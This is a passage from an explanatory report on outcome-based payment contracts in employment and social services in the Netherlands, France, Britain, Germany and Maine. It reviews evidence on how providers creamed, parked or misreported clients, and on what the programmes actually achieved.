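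Among disabled clients, successful searches became about 17 percent shorter (19 log points in the original estimates), and the rise in placements could explain only about 3 percent. We would expect this if providers hurried the more employable disabled clients into work and did little for the others.

Other changes could have had the same effect. More disabled clients dropped out before the programme began, and if they were the hardest to place, the remaining clients would have found work sooner even without parking. Disabled clients also moved towards shorter jobs, which may be quicker to find. The calculation also assumes that all programmes lasted equally long, but most unsuccessful clients on the new terms had left after two years, while some on the old terms stayed for three. That gave slow searchers on the old terms more time to find work, which could raise the average search time.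 Parking is a plausible explanation for the result, but the test cannot measure how many people providers parked or what those people lost.

### Gaming and the provider's risk

Both selection and the signs of parking appeared where providers had the most to lose. With other characteristics held constant, the placement rate for disabled clients was about 11 percentage points lower than for unemployed people, and training and placing them was expensive, so a provider with no fixed fee could easily spend the money and receive nothing. Selection also rose in groups of fewer than 50 clients, where good and bad luck are less likely to cancel out. If each client has a 30 percent chance of finding work, a provider's placement rate will typically differ from 30 percent by about 5 percentage points with 100 clients and by about 14 with ten.

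This fits the standard formula, under which incentives should be weaker when outcomes depend more on luck, and the Dutch administration seems to have reasoned similarly. A type of client with a placement rate 10 percentage points higher in 2002 was about 14 points more likely to be covered later by contracts that paid providers only for placements. Even the disabled clients under these contracts were mostly people whom caseworkers had judged to have good prospects, so the results may understate the effects of extending the same terms to the clients who were hardest to place.

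A provider that did not mind risk would still park clients who cost more to serve than they added in expected fees, so risk is not the only possible explanation. The results for small groups are better evidence that risk matters, because group size does not change the expected profit on each client. But many of the small groups also consisted of disabled people, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

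In 2007 the administration took clients with relatively good job prospects back in-house and left those who were harder to place to private providers. Koning and Heinrich suggest this was the wrong way round, because full payment on placement had brought modest gains among the easier clients, with no sign of gaming, and its problems had arisen among the harder ones. They would have preferred to bring the harder clients in-house, or to reduce the providers' risk by tying less of the fee to placement or by adjusting expected results for the mix of clients. They accept that parking could be efficient if the people providers neglected would have gained little from the service. Their study compared two ways of paying private providers, so it cannot show whether public staff would have served either group better.

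### The French trial

A French trial compared public and private provision of job counselling. In 2007 the public employment service and Unédic, the separate body that paid unemployment benefits, each launched an intensive counselling programme for people at risk of long-term unemployment. Unédic hired private contractors, while the employment service used its own staff. Both programmes lasted six months, limited each adviser to 40 clients and offered weekly meetings. In the standard service, an adviser had about 120 clients and saw them monthly.

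*Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) evaluated the programmes with 43,977 people who had just become unemployed. A computer randomly offered each person a place in the public programme, a place in the private one or only the standard service. People offered a place in either intensive programme could turn it down, and most did.

The contractors received 30 percent of their maximum fee when a client enrolled, 35 percent if the client found a job within six months, and the last 35 percent if the client was still employed six months later. The maximum was between €3,000 and €3,947, depending on the region. Even a contractor that placed nobody received at least €900 per client, while the public programme cost roughly €657. Behaghel and colleagues believe that Unédic set such generous terms to attract firms into a market that did not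 yet exist.

| | Public programme | Private programme |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those offered a place who enrolled | 32% | 43% |
| Left the unemployment register for a job within six months | +10.2 points (3.8) | +4.5 points (2.1) |
| Found a job that met the contract's terms for full payment | +7.2 points (3.6) | +5.0 points (2.1) |
| Net cost per participant | −€1,140 (849) | +€1,162 (506) |

The effects in the table are for people who enrolled, compared with what would have happened to them in the standard service. Without the programmes, about 20 percent of participants would have left the register for a job within six months, so the public programme raised their chances by about half and the private one by less than a quarter. The gap between the programmes is significant only at the 10 percent level. For the kind of job that earned contractors their full fee, the gap was smaller and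 could easily be due to chance. It also narrowed with time. J-PAL's *Public or Private?* (2015), a briefing from a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports effects after 12 months of 8.5 percentage points for the public programme and 6.4 for the private one. But the private programme was clearly more expensive, and Behaghel and colleagues found no sign that it reduced the time people spent on benefits.

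The contractors do not seem to have skimmed. The people who enrolled with them had almost the same predicted chance of finding work as the control group, and differences between the two programmes' clients did not explain the gap in results. Contractors received a large payment for each person they enrolled, so they had good reason to enrol anyone they could, and some pressed the employment service to send more people.

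The private programme was less effective for more employable clients, while the effect of the public one did not vary detectably with employability. Behaghel and colleagues suggest that contractors expected these clients to find work anyway and put less effort into helping them. They call this parking, although here the neglected clients were the ones who were easier to place. If strong candidates search hard on their own, an adviser's time may add little, and the contractor can still collect about €2,000 when they find work.

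The contractors also gained nothing by reporting clients who had stopped looking for work, because a client whom the authorities struck off the register could no longer earn them a fee. Almost none of the private programme's clients lost their registration as a penalty, compared with 2.7 percent of the control group over six months. Unédic had not asked contractors to police clients, so the difference may reflect their instructions as well as their incentives.

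Skill may also explain part of the gap. Where the contractor was a temporary-work agency, the private programme's effect was 10 points smaller than the public programme's in the same area. Where it was a consultancy experienced in helping workers after mass layoffs, the private programme did about as well as the public one. The public programme had also chosen its advisers from staff who applied for the job, and these advisers were unusually motivated.

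The trial cannot isolate the effect of outcome payment because the two programmes differed in their providers, experience and funding, and no group received help from private contractors on a flat fee or from public staff paid for placements. The weak results for employable clients fit an explanation based on incentives but do not prove it. The trial is better evidence on outsourcing as France did it, with new suppliers, a large payment at enrolment and little monitoring of quality. J-PAL lists two similar trials in Sweden and one in Germany, none of which found an advantage for private providers.

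### How different providers respond

Interviews with people who run and staff employment services suggest that providers can respond very differently to similar payment terms. *Creaming and parking in marketised employment services* reports on 148 interviews in Britain and Germany between 2006 and 2014. In both countries, commercial providers sorted clients by how easy they would be to place and were fairly open about it. An adviser at a large British firm admitted that she prioritised the top fifth of her clients, although the scheme paid higher fees for some groups that were harder to place.

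A small German firm earned a fixed fee of €2,000 to €2,500 per placement. Its staff judged clients after five or ten minutes of small talk, and earned a basic €1,200 a month plus €80 for each placement. Unlike most JTPA caseworkers, the people who chose the clients were paid partly by results.

A large German church charity was also paid by results, yet the researchers found no cream-skimming or parking there. Its staff spent two half-days assessing each client's needs, and one employee did not know what would happen if the team missed its placement target. The German employment agency often required its contractors to employ qualified social workers, who tended to resist neglecting the hardest clients. Managers could not replace them with people who cared more about results. This was only one organisation, and the evidence is mostly its own account of its work.

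*Insertion as an alternative to workfare* (Schulte, Greer and colleagues, 2018) is based on interviews with 34 people in Seine-Saint-Denis, a poor district outside Paris. Local services there helped people with social problems as well as with finding work, and advisers had wide freedom in how they did it. Parking would have defeated the purpose of these services, which French law treats as an entitlement. *'Creaming and Parking' in Marketized Welfare-to-Work Services* (Greer, Schulte and colleagues, 2015), which drew on more than 300 interviews in all three countries, likewise found no systematic cream-skimming or parking in France. But French providers faced little competition, and payment by results was still experimental there, so their professional values had not been tested in the way the German charity's had.

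Resisting the incentive can also be expensive. The charity's managers thought only a fifth of their clients were ready for work, and planned to leave the scheme if they placed fewer than that. A British local authority used other public money to give every client the help they needed, but it had begun to withdraw by refusing new referrals. If providers like these leave, such contracts will increasingly go to organisations more willing to park their clients.

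## The UK Work Programme and higher fees for harder cases

In the Netherlands, selection and the signs of parking appeared among clients who were expensive to place and unlikely to earn the provider a fee. Britain tried to solve this problem by paying contractors more for harder cases. Under its Work Programme, which took clients from 2011 to 2017, a contractor could earn up to £13,720 for getting one kind of client into lasting work and up to £3,285 for another. Nearly two million people went through the programme, which cost about £2.9 billion.

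The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) divided Great Britain into 18 areas and signed 40 contracts with 18 organisations, most of them private companies. These prime contractors could help clients themselves or pay subcontractors, of which about 700 took part. DWP left the choice of methods almost entirely to the contractors. Public job centres sent people to the programme, usually after nine to 12 months of unemployment, and clients stayed for two years. Most had to take part or risk losing benefits.

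Each area had two or three prime contractors, and job centres assigned clients to them at random, so contractors could not choose the easier clients. Random assignment also gave the contractors in an area similar caseloads, so DWP could compare their results directly and send more clients to the better performers, which it began doing in August 2013. But contractors still decided how much help each client got.

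Contractors could earn an attachment fee when a client joined, a job outcome fee once the client had worked for 13 or 26 weeks, and a sustainment payment for every further four weeks in work, up to a limit. The table shows the rates in DWP's *Work Programme* (2014), a summary of the programme's costs. Jobseeker's Allowance was for unemployed people who were expected to look for work. Employment and Support Allowance, which was replacing Incapacity Benefit, was for people whose illness or disability limited how much they could work.

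| Payment group | Attachment fee, first year | Job outcome fee | Weeks in work to earn it | Sustainment payments | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker's Allowance, aged 18 to 24 | £400 | £1,200 | 26 | 13 × £170 | £3,810 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, 25 and over | £400 | £1,200 | 26 | 13 × £215 | £4,395 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, early entry | £400 | £1,200 | 13 | 20 × £250 | £6,600 |
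| Jobseeker's Allowance, formerly on Incapacity Benefit | £400 | £1,200 | 13 | 20 × £250 | £6,600 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, leaving prison | £400 | £1,200 | 26 | 20 × £200 | £5,600 |
| Employment and Support Allowance, volunteers | £400 | £1,000 | 13 | 20 × £115 | £3,700 |
| Employment and Support Allowance, new claimants | £600 | £1,200 | 13 | 20 × £235 | £6,500 |
| Employment and Support Allowance, formerly on Incapacity Benefit | £600 | £3,500 | 13 | 26 × £370 | £13,720 |
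| Incapacity Benefit or Income Support | £400 | £1,000 | 13 | 13 × £145 | £3,285 |

The job outcome fees are maximums, because DWP had invited bidders to offer discounts. DWP cut the attachment fee to 75 percent of its original level in the second year and 50 percent in the third, and abolished it in July 2014. In the first year, few clients had worked long enough to earn contractors any other fee, so attachment fees made up 94 percent of DWP's payments. By 2013/14 their share had fallen to 14 percent.

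For most of the harder groups, the extra money came from sustainment payments. A contractor earned the same £1,200 job outcome fee for a new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance as for a jobseeker over 25, though it had to wait only half as long for the money. To collect the rest of the higher fee, it had to keep the sick or disabled client in work for another 80 weeks.

### Different clients at the same price

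DWP grouped clients mainly by the benefit they claimed, which is a rough guide to how hard someone is to place. Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2014), in *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?*, interviewed four prime contractors and 14 of their subcontractors. One interviewee described a client who carried a mirror in his pocket to ward off evil spirits. Because he claimed Jobseeker's Allowance, DWP classed him as one of the easier cases. Some former Incapacity Benefit claimants needed little help to find a job but could bring in the highest fee.

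Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, estimated how much job prospects varied within the payment groups. DWP's records were not public, so they searched a large household survey for people who would have qualified for the programme. They found 933, in four payment groups that accounted for about 90 percent of referrals, and could follow 528 of them for roughly the next year. They then used personal characteristics, such as health and whether English was someone's first language, to predict each person's chance of entering sustained work, defined as three or six months of employment depending on the group.

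Carter and Whitworth ranked the 528 people by their predicted chance of finding work and divided them into ten equal bands. About 37 percent of the top band found sustained work, compared with less than 2 percent of the bottom band. Nearly all the variation in predicted chances was within the payment groups, and knowing someone's group barely helped predict whether they would find work.

Suppose one person from the top band and one from the bottom band are both jobseekers over 25. A contractor can earn at most £3,995 in outcome fees for either, but on average it would earn up to about £1,480 for someone like the first and less than £80 for someone like the second.

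Carter and Whitworth proposed setting fees by predicted chance instead of by benefit. In the simplest version,

fee = k / predicted chance of sustained work,

where k keeps total spending the same. Someone with a 5 percent chance would carry four times the fee of someone with a 20 percent chance, so both would bring in the same amount on average. Since predictions for individuals are often wrong, Carter and Whitworth preferred a few broad bands. The three-tenths of clients with the best prospects might carry a low fee, for example, the next three-tenths a medium one and the remaining four-tenths a high one.

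The model ranked people sensibly but was poor at predicting which individuals would find sustained work. About 95 people in the sample did, and the model had given only 6 percent of them a better-than-even chance. Carter and Whitworth also appear to have tested the model on the same people they used to build it, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is. They present it as a proof of concept that needs larger datasets.

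The survey also did not measure how much help would raise each person's chances or what that help would cost. In the earlier two-client example, those two factors decided whether the hard client was worth serving. Two people may each have a 5 percent chance, one because she has no childcare and the other because he is seriously ill. A contractor that earns the same high fee for both may well help the first and park the second.

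Ministers knew that the payment groups were crude. Chris Grayling, then the employment minister, told a parliamentary committee that he had wanted something simple to administer that left no scope for debate. This has some merit, because a contractor can hardly dispute which benefit a client is claiming. If the fee depended on a questionnaire about health and housing, the contractor would have a reason to influence the answers.

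### How contractors divided their time

Many contractors ignored the payment groups when deciding how much help to give. Some sorted new clients into green, amber and red by how soon they might find work. A subcontractor told Rees and colleagues that green clients came in once or twice a week and amber clients at least once a fortnight, while a red client might get a phone call once a month. The subcontractor said people avoided the word "parking" because it was "politically incorrect", but added that "it's happening".

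Some of the neglect was accidental, because advisers did not always know which specialist could help a client with an addiction or a mental illness. One subcontractor sent its own staff to work beside a prime contractor's advisers and remind them which specialists could help. Another interviewee argued that some clients only appeared to be parked, because they needed treatment for drug or alcohol problems before anyone could help them look for work. A monthly call may be reasonable for such clients.

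The contractors' budgets are harder to explain in this way. The National Audit Office's *The Work Programme* (2014) compared spending plans under 20 contracts. When they bid, contractors expected to spend an average of £1,360 on each new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance. They later cut this to £630. They planned to spend more, £870, on each jobseeker over 25, although the fee for that group was lower.

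Disappointing results help explain the cut. DWP had expected 22 percent of this group to find lasting work, but only 11 percent of the first people to complete the programme did. With outcome fees of up to £5,900 per success, a contractor could expect up to £1,298 per client at the expected rate and £649 at the actual rate. Jobseekers over 25 brought in up to £1,079 each, because 27 percent of them succeeded and their outcome fees were up to £3,995. To match that, DWP would have had to pay about £9,800 for each success in the harder group.

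Even at the original success rate, the fee gave contractors little reason to spend £1,360 on an additional client. That spending pays for itself only if it raises the client's chance of lasting work by 23 percentage points (£1,360 / £5,900), which would be a large effect for any employment service. Contractors gave auditors other reasons for the cut. For example, DWP had begun to send people with longer-lasting health conditions, and contractors thought group sessions and less frequent contact suited these clients better.

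Rees and colleagues also looked for signs of parking in the programme's early results. By September 2013, just under 15 percent of referrals had led to a job outcome fee, but the rate was much higher in two payment groups and much lower in several others. Disabled clients had lower success rates than other clients under all 40 contracts. Younger lone parents did worse than other young clients under most contracts, while older lone parents tended to do better than other clients their age.

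Rees and colleagues argue that well-set fees would have produced fairly similar results across the groups. But two people may have very different chances of finding work even when the fees give a contractor equal reason to help them. Disabled clients would probably have had lower success rates even if nobody had parked them. The interviews and budgets are better evidence of parking than the gaps in success rates.

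Later client surveys were more favourable. Most clients thought they had received enough support, although disabled people were significantly more likely to disagree. About one in ten received nothing beyond meetings with an adviser.

The final figures were better overall but still poor for many of the hardest cases. *Work Programme statistical summary* (Mackenzie and Kerr, 2020) reports 630,000 job outcomes, or 32 percent of referrals, compared with DWP's minimum of 530,000. In a combined category that included the former Incapacity Benefit claimants with the £13,720 fee, only 12 percent of clients achieved a job outcome, against an expected 18 percent. Only one contract reached the minimum for this category. DWP attached no bonuses or penalties to that minimum because some of the clients were volunteers.

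### Gaming and the return on spending

DWP set its minimum by estimating how many clients would find work without the programme and adding 10 percent. By that estimate, a contractor that exactly met its minimum would collect 10 of every 11 job outcome fees for jobs that clients would have found anyway. A contractor could beat the minimum without having an impact, because the economy was recovering.

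DWP published no quantitative estimate of the programme's impact until 2020. The programme had started everywhere at once, so there was no suitable comparison group. Kay and Marlow (2020), in *The Work Programme*, used the programme's closure to find one. They compared people aged 25 and over who reached 12 months of unemployment between January and March 2017, when job centres could still refer them, with similar people who reached that point in the following three months. They tracked both groups for two years.

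The earlier group spent 17 more days in work and 26 fewer days on out-of-work benefits. But only 38 percent of its members had taken part in the programme. Kay and Marlow assumed the programme had no effect on the other 62 percent, so they divided the differences by 0.38. Allowing for rounding, this gives 46 more days in work and 70 fewer on benefits per participant.

The main risk with this method is that something else changed between the two quarters. Kay and Marlow checked this by comparing other neighbouring quarters in which the programme's availability had not changed, and found differences of up to six days in work and nine days on benefits. They therefore give a range of 30 to 63 more days in work and 47 to 93 fewer on benefits. When they compared participants directly with similar people from after the closure, they found 37 more days in work but only 25 fewer on benefits. They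 trust this comparison less because job centres had not referred everyone who was eligible, and the people they did refer may have differed from the rest.

DWP's short summary, *The Work Programme Evaluation 2020*, reports a return of £3.21 for each £1 spent. This is the return to the Exchequer (the whole government budget) from lower benefit payments, higher tax receipts and savings on administration and health care. It assumes that the gains continue without shrinking for two years after the tracking ended. Over the two years that Kay and Marlow observed, the return was £1.50, with a range of £1.00 to £2.01. DWP itself got back £0.83 for each £1 in that time, counting only savings on benefits and administration.

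These figures come from the programme's last months, when contractors had far fewer new clients than at the start, and cover only long-term jobseekers aged 25 and over. They do not show whether the programme helped people on Employment and Support Allowance, for whom the evidence of parking is strongest. They also do not account for jobs that participants took but other people would otherwise have got.

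Still, a programme can pay for itself while its contractors park many of their clients. Suppose a contractor parks 50 of its 100 clients, who gain nothing, and helps the other 50 work an extra 92 days each. The average gain is 46 days, the same as if all 100 had gained 46. The Work Programme cost about £1,417 per participant, so at a return of £1.50 per £1, the government saved about £2,130 on each. If savings are proportional to the average gain, the government would have broken even over the two years with a gain a third smaller.

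Paying for outcomes also spares the government some of the cost of parking. After DWP abolished the attachment fee, it paid the contractor nothing for a parked client who never found work. But the client still lost the chance of a job, and the government kept paying benefits that a better service might have saved. Kay and Marlow cannot measure these losses because they compare the programme with no programme, rather than with one in which contractors helped everyone.

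### Other ways to protect hard cases

Carter and Whitworth list, but do not test, several other remedies that governments have tried or proposed. One is to raise the fee per job as a contractor places more clients. If a contractor earns £2,000 for each of the first 30 jobs per 100 clients and £5,000 for each one after that, it has a reason to keep going once it has placed the easy clients. Nobody has to decide in advance who is hard to help. But the higher fee gives no incentive to a contractor that expects to place only 20 of every 100 clients.

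The Work Programme included a bonus of this kind, worth £1,000 for each job outcome above 118 percent of the minimum in three large groups. But DWP's measure of performance compared job outcomes with the same year's referrals, so it was very sensitive to changes in referrals, which were falling. If a contractor placed 200 people in a year when 1,000 joined, and another 200 in a later year when 500 joined, its success rate would double from 20 to 40 percent even if the service had not improved. Many of the second 200 would have joined in earlier years. The National Audit Office expected all 40 contracts, including the worst performers, to qualify for bonuses in 2014/15, at a cost of £31 million. DWP estimated an accurate measure would have reduced this to £6 million.

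Governments can also run separate programmes, or separate streams within one programme, for different kinds of client. Britain did this before 2011. The National Audit Office estimated that Britain's earlier programme for people on incapacity benefits got 12 percent of them into lasting work, about the same as the Work Programme's 11 percent. From 2009 Australia used a statistical profile, the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, to place clients in four streams with different fees. Carter and Whitworth modelled their own proposal on this system, but they acknowledge that Australia had to reform it repeatedly because of parking, clients placed in the wrong stream and gaming by providers.

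Australia also gave providers star ratings, which compared their results after adjusting for the characteristics of their clients and local areas. The adjustment is fairer to providers with difficult caseloads, but it can only cover recorded characteristics. Britain allocated clients at random among the contractors in each area, which made those contractors comparable without a statistical model. Under either system, a contractor can still improve its standing by concentrating on the clients whose results cost least to improve.

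Milestone payments reward progress before or after someone finds a job. The Work Programme's sustainment payments rewarded progress after someone found a job, and contractors received 76 percent of those available for clients who had already earned them a job outcome fee. Clients aged 18 to 24 spent 27 percent more months in sustained work than DWP estimated for an earlier programme, but those over 25 spent only 3 percent more. Carter and Whitworth suggest milestones before employment for people who are unlikely to find work soon. These payments would give contractors some reward for helping such clients, but unless DWP chose the milestones well, contractors could earn them without bringing anyone closer to a job.

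Minimum service guarantees are meant to stop parking directly, by requiring contractors to give everyone a certain amount of help. DWP let each contractor write its own. The 18 contractors produced 212 standards, many of them vague, and only four contractors set different standards for different groups. The National Audit Office found that DWP could not monitor the standards effectively. Officials checked 1,000 randomly chosen case files a month and found that 46 percent of clients had no contact with their contractor in the previous two months. But the sample included people who had already left the programme, and officials did not break the results down by payment group, so DWP could not tell from the figure who was being parked. Many clients were also poorly placed to enforce the guarantees, because they did not know about them or how to complain.

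### Later contracts in Britain and Australia

Britain's next programme, the Work and Health Programme, began in 2017 and served disabled people as well as the long-term unemployed. It paid contractors a service fee regardless of results, plus payments for employment outcomes. Each client had a key worker for up to 15 months.

DWP's *Work and Health Programme evaluation* (2023) reports survey results from a randomised trial comparing the programme with normal job centre support. Among volunteers, 27 percent had done some work since starting, compared with 22 percent of the control group. At the second survey, 19 percent were in work, compared with 16 percent of the control group. Among long-term unemployed people who were required to join, the differences were not statistically significant. The trial tested the whole programme, so it cannot show whether the service fee reduced parking.

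DWP also funded job centres in four local authorities to provide an equivalent service with public staff. Of their clients, 23 percent had started work and 14 percent were in work at the second survey. DWP describes this as consistent with the contractors' results, though few of these clients took part in the survey. As in the French trial, using contractors had no clear advantage.

The Work Programme's results also informed Restart, a later British scheme for long-term unemployed people. Kay and Marlow's evidence came from long-term jobseekers, so it applies fairly well to Restart, but it would be a weaker basis for contracts to help people with serious health problems.

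Australia still pays more for some harder cases. Under its current system, Workforce Australia, providers earn a bonus when someone who has been unemployed for more than two years finds work and keeps it. For a job that counts only as a partial outcome, the bonus is A$1,068 after 12 weeks and A$2,136 after 26. Length of unemployment is easy to check, but people unemployed that long differ as widely as those in Britain's payment groups. The cut-off may also reward delay, since a provider could earn more by waiting a few weeks to place a client who has been unemployed for 23 months.

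## Reported success and real effect in Maine, England and Utah

When Maine began rewarding clinics for results in the 1990s, it relied on what the clinics reported. An official can check whether a client has a job by asking the employer, but it is much harder to check whether someone has stopped drinking. In England and Utah, the main doubt was whether the services had caused the results. Councils and investors collected money for families and children who did well, but nobody had established how the same people would have done without the service.

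### Maine's treatment contracts

Maine's Office of Substance Abuse funded non-profit organisations to treat people with drug and alcohol problems. From the 1993 financial year it scored them on efficiency (whether they delivered the amount of service in the contract) and effectiveness (how clients were doing when they left). A client counted in an organisation's favour if, for example, they had been abstinent for the previous 30 days, had kept a job or had not been in trouble with the police. The Office also scored organisations on serving groups it considered harder to treat, such as homeless people and people who had injected drugs.

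The state reviewed each organisation's results once a year and could then change its next contract for better or worse, but it did not pay clinics a set fee for each success. This account comes from *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes* (Carlo, Benson and colleagues, 2020), a review of 17 American payment schemes for mental health and addiction care. Effectiveness scores rose overall after the new contracts began. Organisations that depended heavily on the Office's money also delivered more of the service they had promised, but there was no detectable change in service to the harder groups.

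The effectiveness scores came from forms that clinicians filled in when a client arrived and again when the client left. Clinicians could therefore improve a result by misreporting on either form, or on both. Suppose a client drank on 20 days a month before treatment and 12 days a month after it, a reduction of eight days. A clinician could write 24 on the first form and eight on the second, both plausible figures, and report a reduction of 16 days.

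Lu (1999), in *Separating the True Effect from Gaming in Incentive‐Based Contracts in Health Care*, developed a way to estimate how much of the improvement came from changed reporting. The method treats a client's true result as a latent variable, which is a quantity that nobody observes but that affects several things people do observe. One of these has to be an objective measure that clinicians cannot distort. In a much simplified form,

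change in reported result = change in true result + change in reporting

change in objective measure = k × change in true result.

Suppose the objective measure is the share of clients who stay out of hospital. Before the contracts, clinics with abstinence rates 10 points higher than others kept 5 points more of their clients out of hospital, so k is 0.5. After the contracts begin, reported abstinence rises by 12 points but the share staying out of hospital rises by only 3. That implies a true improvement of 3 / 0.5 = 6 points, and changed reporting accounts for the other 6. (These numbers are invented.)

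With this method nobody has to inspect the clinics or find out the truth about any one client, but it relies on k staying the same. If clinics started to concentrate on abstinence and gave less attention to clients' general health, hospital stays would improve less than expected even if every report were honest, and the shift in effort would look like misreporting. Lu found evidence of misreporting in Maine, and it held up in most alternative versions of the analysis.

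Lu and Ma (2006) checked for misreporting more directly in *Financial Incentives and Gaming in Alcohol Treatment*. They compared two records of each of about 700 episodes of alcohol treatment between 1990 and 1995, the form sent to the state and the clinic's own medical notes. Carlo and colleagues report that this study, too, linked the contracts to an increase in misreporting. Clinicians wrote both records, but only the form affected the clinic's score. If some clinicians adjusted their notes to match the form, the comparison would miss the misreporting, so the true amount may have been larger.

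### Fewer severe cases

Clinics could also raise their scores by treating people who were less ill. Shen (2003) compared 2,367 outpatient clients whose treatment the Office paid for with a control group of 3,185 covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. After the new contracts began, the share of clients in the most severe category fell by 7 percent among the Office's clients and rose by 2 percent among Medicaid clients. The difference remained after Shen controlled for other client characteristics.

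Misreporting is unlikely to explain the fall in the share of clients recorded as severe. A clinician who wants to show a large improvement has a reason to make clients look worse on arrival, which would have raised that share. The real fall may therefore have been larger than the recorded one.

It is less clear that the fall did any harm. An outpatient clinic that offers an hour of counselling a week might see a man who needs supervised withdrawal from alcohol. Its share of severe cases falls by the same amount whether it refers him to a residential unit, where he gets better care, or tells him there are no places and he goes home. Shen's figures cover only outpatient programmes and cannot distinguish between the two.

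Lu, Ma and Yuan (2000), in *Risk Selection and Matching in Performance-Based Contracting*, argue that much of the change came from better matching between clients and clinics. Under the old contracts, a clinic's income did not depend on whether treatment worked, so it had no financial reason to refer clients it was poorly equipped to help. They found that under the new contracts, clinics referred more clients elsewhere and matched the intensity of treatment more closely to the severity of illness. They also tested for dumping, in which clinics get rid of unprofitable patients, and estimated an increase that was not statistically significant. Better matching is therefore a good explanation for at least part of what Shen found, though some clinics may still have turned people away.

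Maine later replaced these contracts with a version that combined a base payment with bonuses and penalties and assessed clinics every quarter. According to Carlo and colleagues, two studies found no change in how clinics delivered care or how much treatment clients used, and the one that looked for selection found none. The new version seems to have removed both the selection and the intended effect of the earlier contracts. Carlo and colleagues also found that researchers had looked for gaming or selection in only eight of the 17 schemes in their review, so some of the improvements reported for the other nine may not be real.

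### Turning around 120,000 families

In April 2012 the British government launched the Troubled Families Programme in England, with £448 million and a promise to "turn around" 120,000 families. All 152 local authorities responsible for schools and social care took part, with considerable freedom to design the service. The official evaluation, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), describes how the payments worked and estimates the programme's impact.

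The figure of 120,000 came from a survey analysis that counted families with at least five of seven disadvantages, such as bad housing, a low income or a mother with mental health problems. The programme used different criteria. A family qualified if its members were involved in crime or antisocial behaviour, its children were missing school and an adult was on out-of-work benefits. Two of these were enough if the family also met the council's own definition of a high cost to public services. Nobody had estimated how many families in England met these criteria, so a council's quota did not necessarily reflect the number of such families in its area.

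A council could receive up to £4,000 per family, part of it when work began and the rest for results. The government expected councils to claim the results payment after about a year. A council could claim it if an adult had moved off benefits into lasting work, or if school attendance, antisocial behaviour and youth offending had improved by set amounts. It did not have to show that its work had caused the change. By 2015 councils had claimed for nearly all of the 120,000 families. According to a blog post by Mills (2016), the department in charge announced a success rate of almost 100 percent and huge savings, and many commentators thought this too good to be true.

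Day and colleagues compared families in the programme with families who met at least two of the main criteria but had not yet started. They used national records on benefits, employment, schooling and crime, and had data from 56 councils on about a quarter of the families. The two groups were already very different a year before the programme, when 57 percent of the participating families had an adult on out-of-work benefits, compared with 28 percent of the others. The evaluators therefore used propensity score matching, which selects or weights comparison families so that the two groups have similar characteristics and histories. They also surveyed 495 families about nine months after joining and 314 who were just about to start.

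In the table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Result | Programme | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on out-of-work benefits after 18 months | 45.3% | 45.3% | 0.0 |
| Adults in work after 18 months | 40.7% | 43.6% | −2.9 |
| Adults cautioned or convicted, months 7 to 18 | 8.7% | 7.8% | +1.0 |
| Children cautioned or convicted, months 7 to 18 | 5.8% | 5.7% | +0.1 |
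| Children absent from school at least 15% of the time | 20.3% | 21.2% | −0.9 |
| Children in care after 12 months | 3.1% | 4.8% | −1.7* |
| Families who said they were managing well financially (survey) | 69% | 59% | +10* |

The programme made no detectable difference to the results that councils were paid for. Families in it felt more hopeful and more in control of their lives, and more of them said they were managing well financially, but 79 percent of each group had kept up with their bills. The lower share of children in care is the best sign of a practical benefit, and it is large, at about a third of the comparison rate. But it is one of very few significant results among dozens of comparisons, and with that many, some will be significant by chance.

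The evaluation had serious weaknesses. Some councils supplied poor data, and the evaluators had to assume that anyone they could not find in the employment records was out of work. The matching worked badly for youth offending and for one of the two measures of school absence. About 70 percent of the surveyed families were still receiving help when interviewed, so it may have been too early to see the full effect. Day and colleagues accept these points but argue that a programme with delayed benefits would normally show some early change, particularly in employment, and they found almost none. The survey and the administrative records also produced similar results, despite having different weaknesses.

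### How a family could turn itself around

Day and colleagues attribute the gap between the claims and the impact mainly to what they call outcome churn, meaning that families' problems come and go. When councils contacted families they had found in old records, some no longer qualified because someone had taken steps towards work or a child had gone back to school. Later searches found other families who had not qualified before. A council that enrols families during a bad spell and claims for them during a good one will record many successes even if it does nothing in between.

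Suppose a family has a chance q of meeting the payment target in any half-year without help, and that each half-year is independent of the last. The chance that it meets the target at least once in n half-years is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.4, a council could claim for 64 percent of its families after one year, 87 percent after two and 95 percent after three. Real families' good and bad spells are not independent, and the figure would rise more slowly for those with the most persistent problems. Still, a rule that lets the council wait for a good spell and keep the money afterwards can be expected to produce a success rate close to 100 percent. Job training centres in the United States similarly waited for a client to find work before closing the file.

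The government allowed for results that would have happened anyway by cutting payments by one sixth. It took that fraction from an estimate for employment programmes, which did not account for fluctuations in truancy and offending or the help families were already getting from ordinary services. The evaluation suggests that most of the improvements would have happened anyway. Day and colleagues point to a pilot scheme for reducing reoffending that handled this better by paying only if its results were significantly better than those of a comparable group.

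There is less evidence of false recording and selection here than in Maine. According to the councils, 93 percent of the families in the administrative data met at least two of the national criteria, but national records confirmed this for only 39 percent. The difference is weak evidence of false recording, because Day and colleagues attribute it mostly to gaps in the national data, which had no reliable measure of antisocial behaviour, for example. On selection, 34 percent of councils in an early survey said they started with the families in greatest need, and only 4 percent with those in least need.

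The government's hopes for the programme had come largely from an evaluation of earlier Family Intervention Projects, which did use a comparison group and found impressive effects. But the results came from a small number of areas, and the projects' own staff had collected and recorded them. If the staff's reports on the families in the projects were too favourable, the comparison group could not correct for that.

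In a second phase, from 2015 to 2020, the government planned to reach another 400,000 families and gave councils more say over who qualified. *The first Troubled Families Programme*, an official overview of the first phase, describes a new evaluation that would match families to national records every six months and follow them for five years. *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015 to 2020* reports a positive impact on a number of outcomes against a matched comparison group. The services, the families and the evaluation had all changed, so one cannot credit the better results to any single change. The later programme may have worked better, or the longer follow-up may have picked up benefits that the first evaluation came too early to detect.

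### Utah's preschool bond

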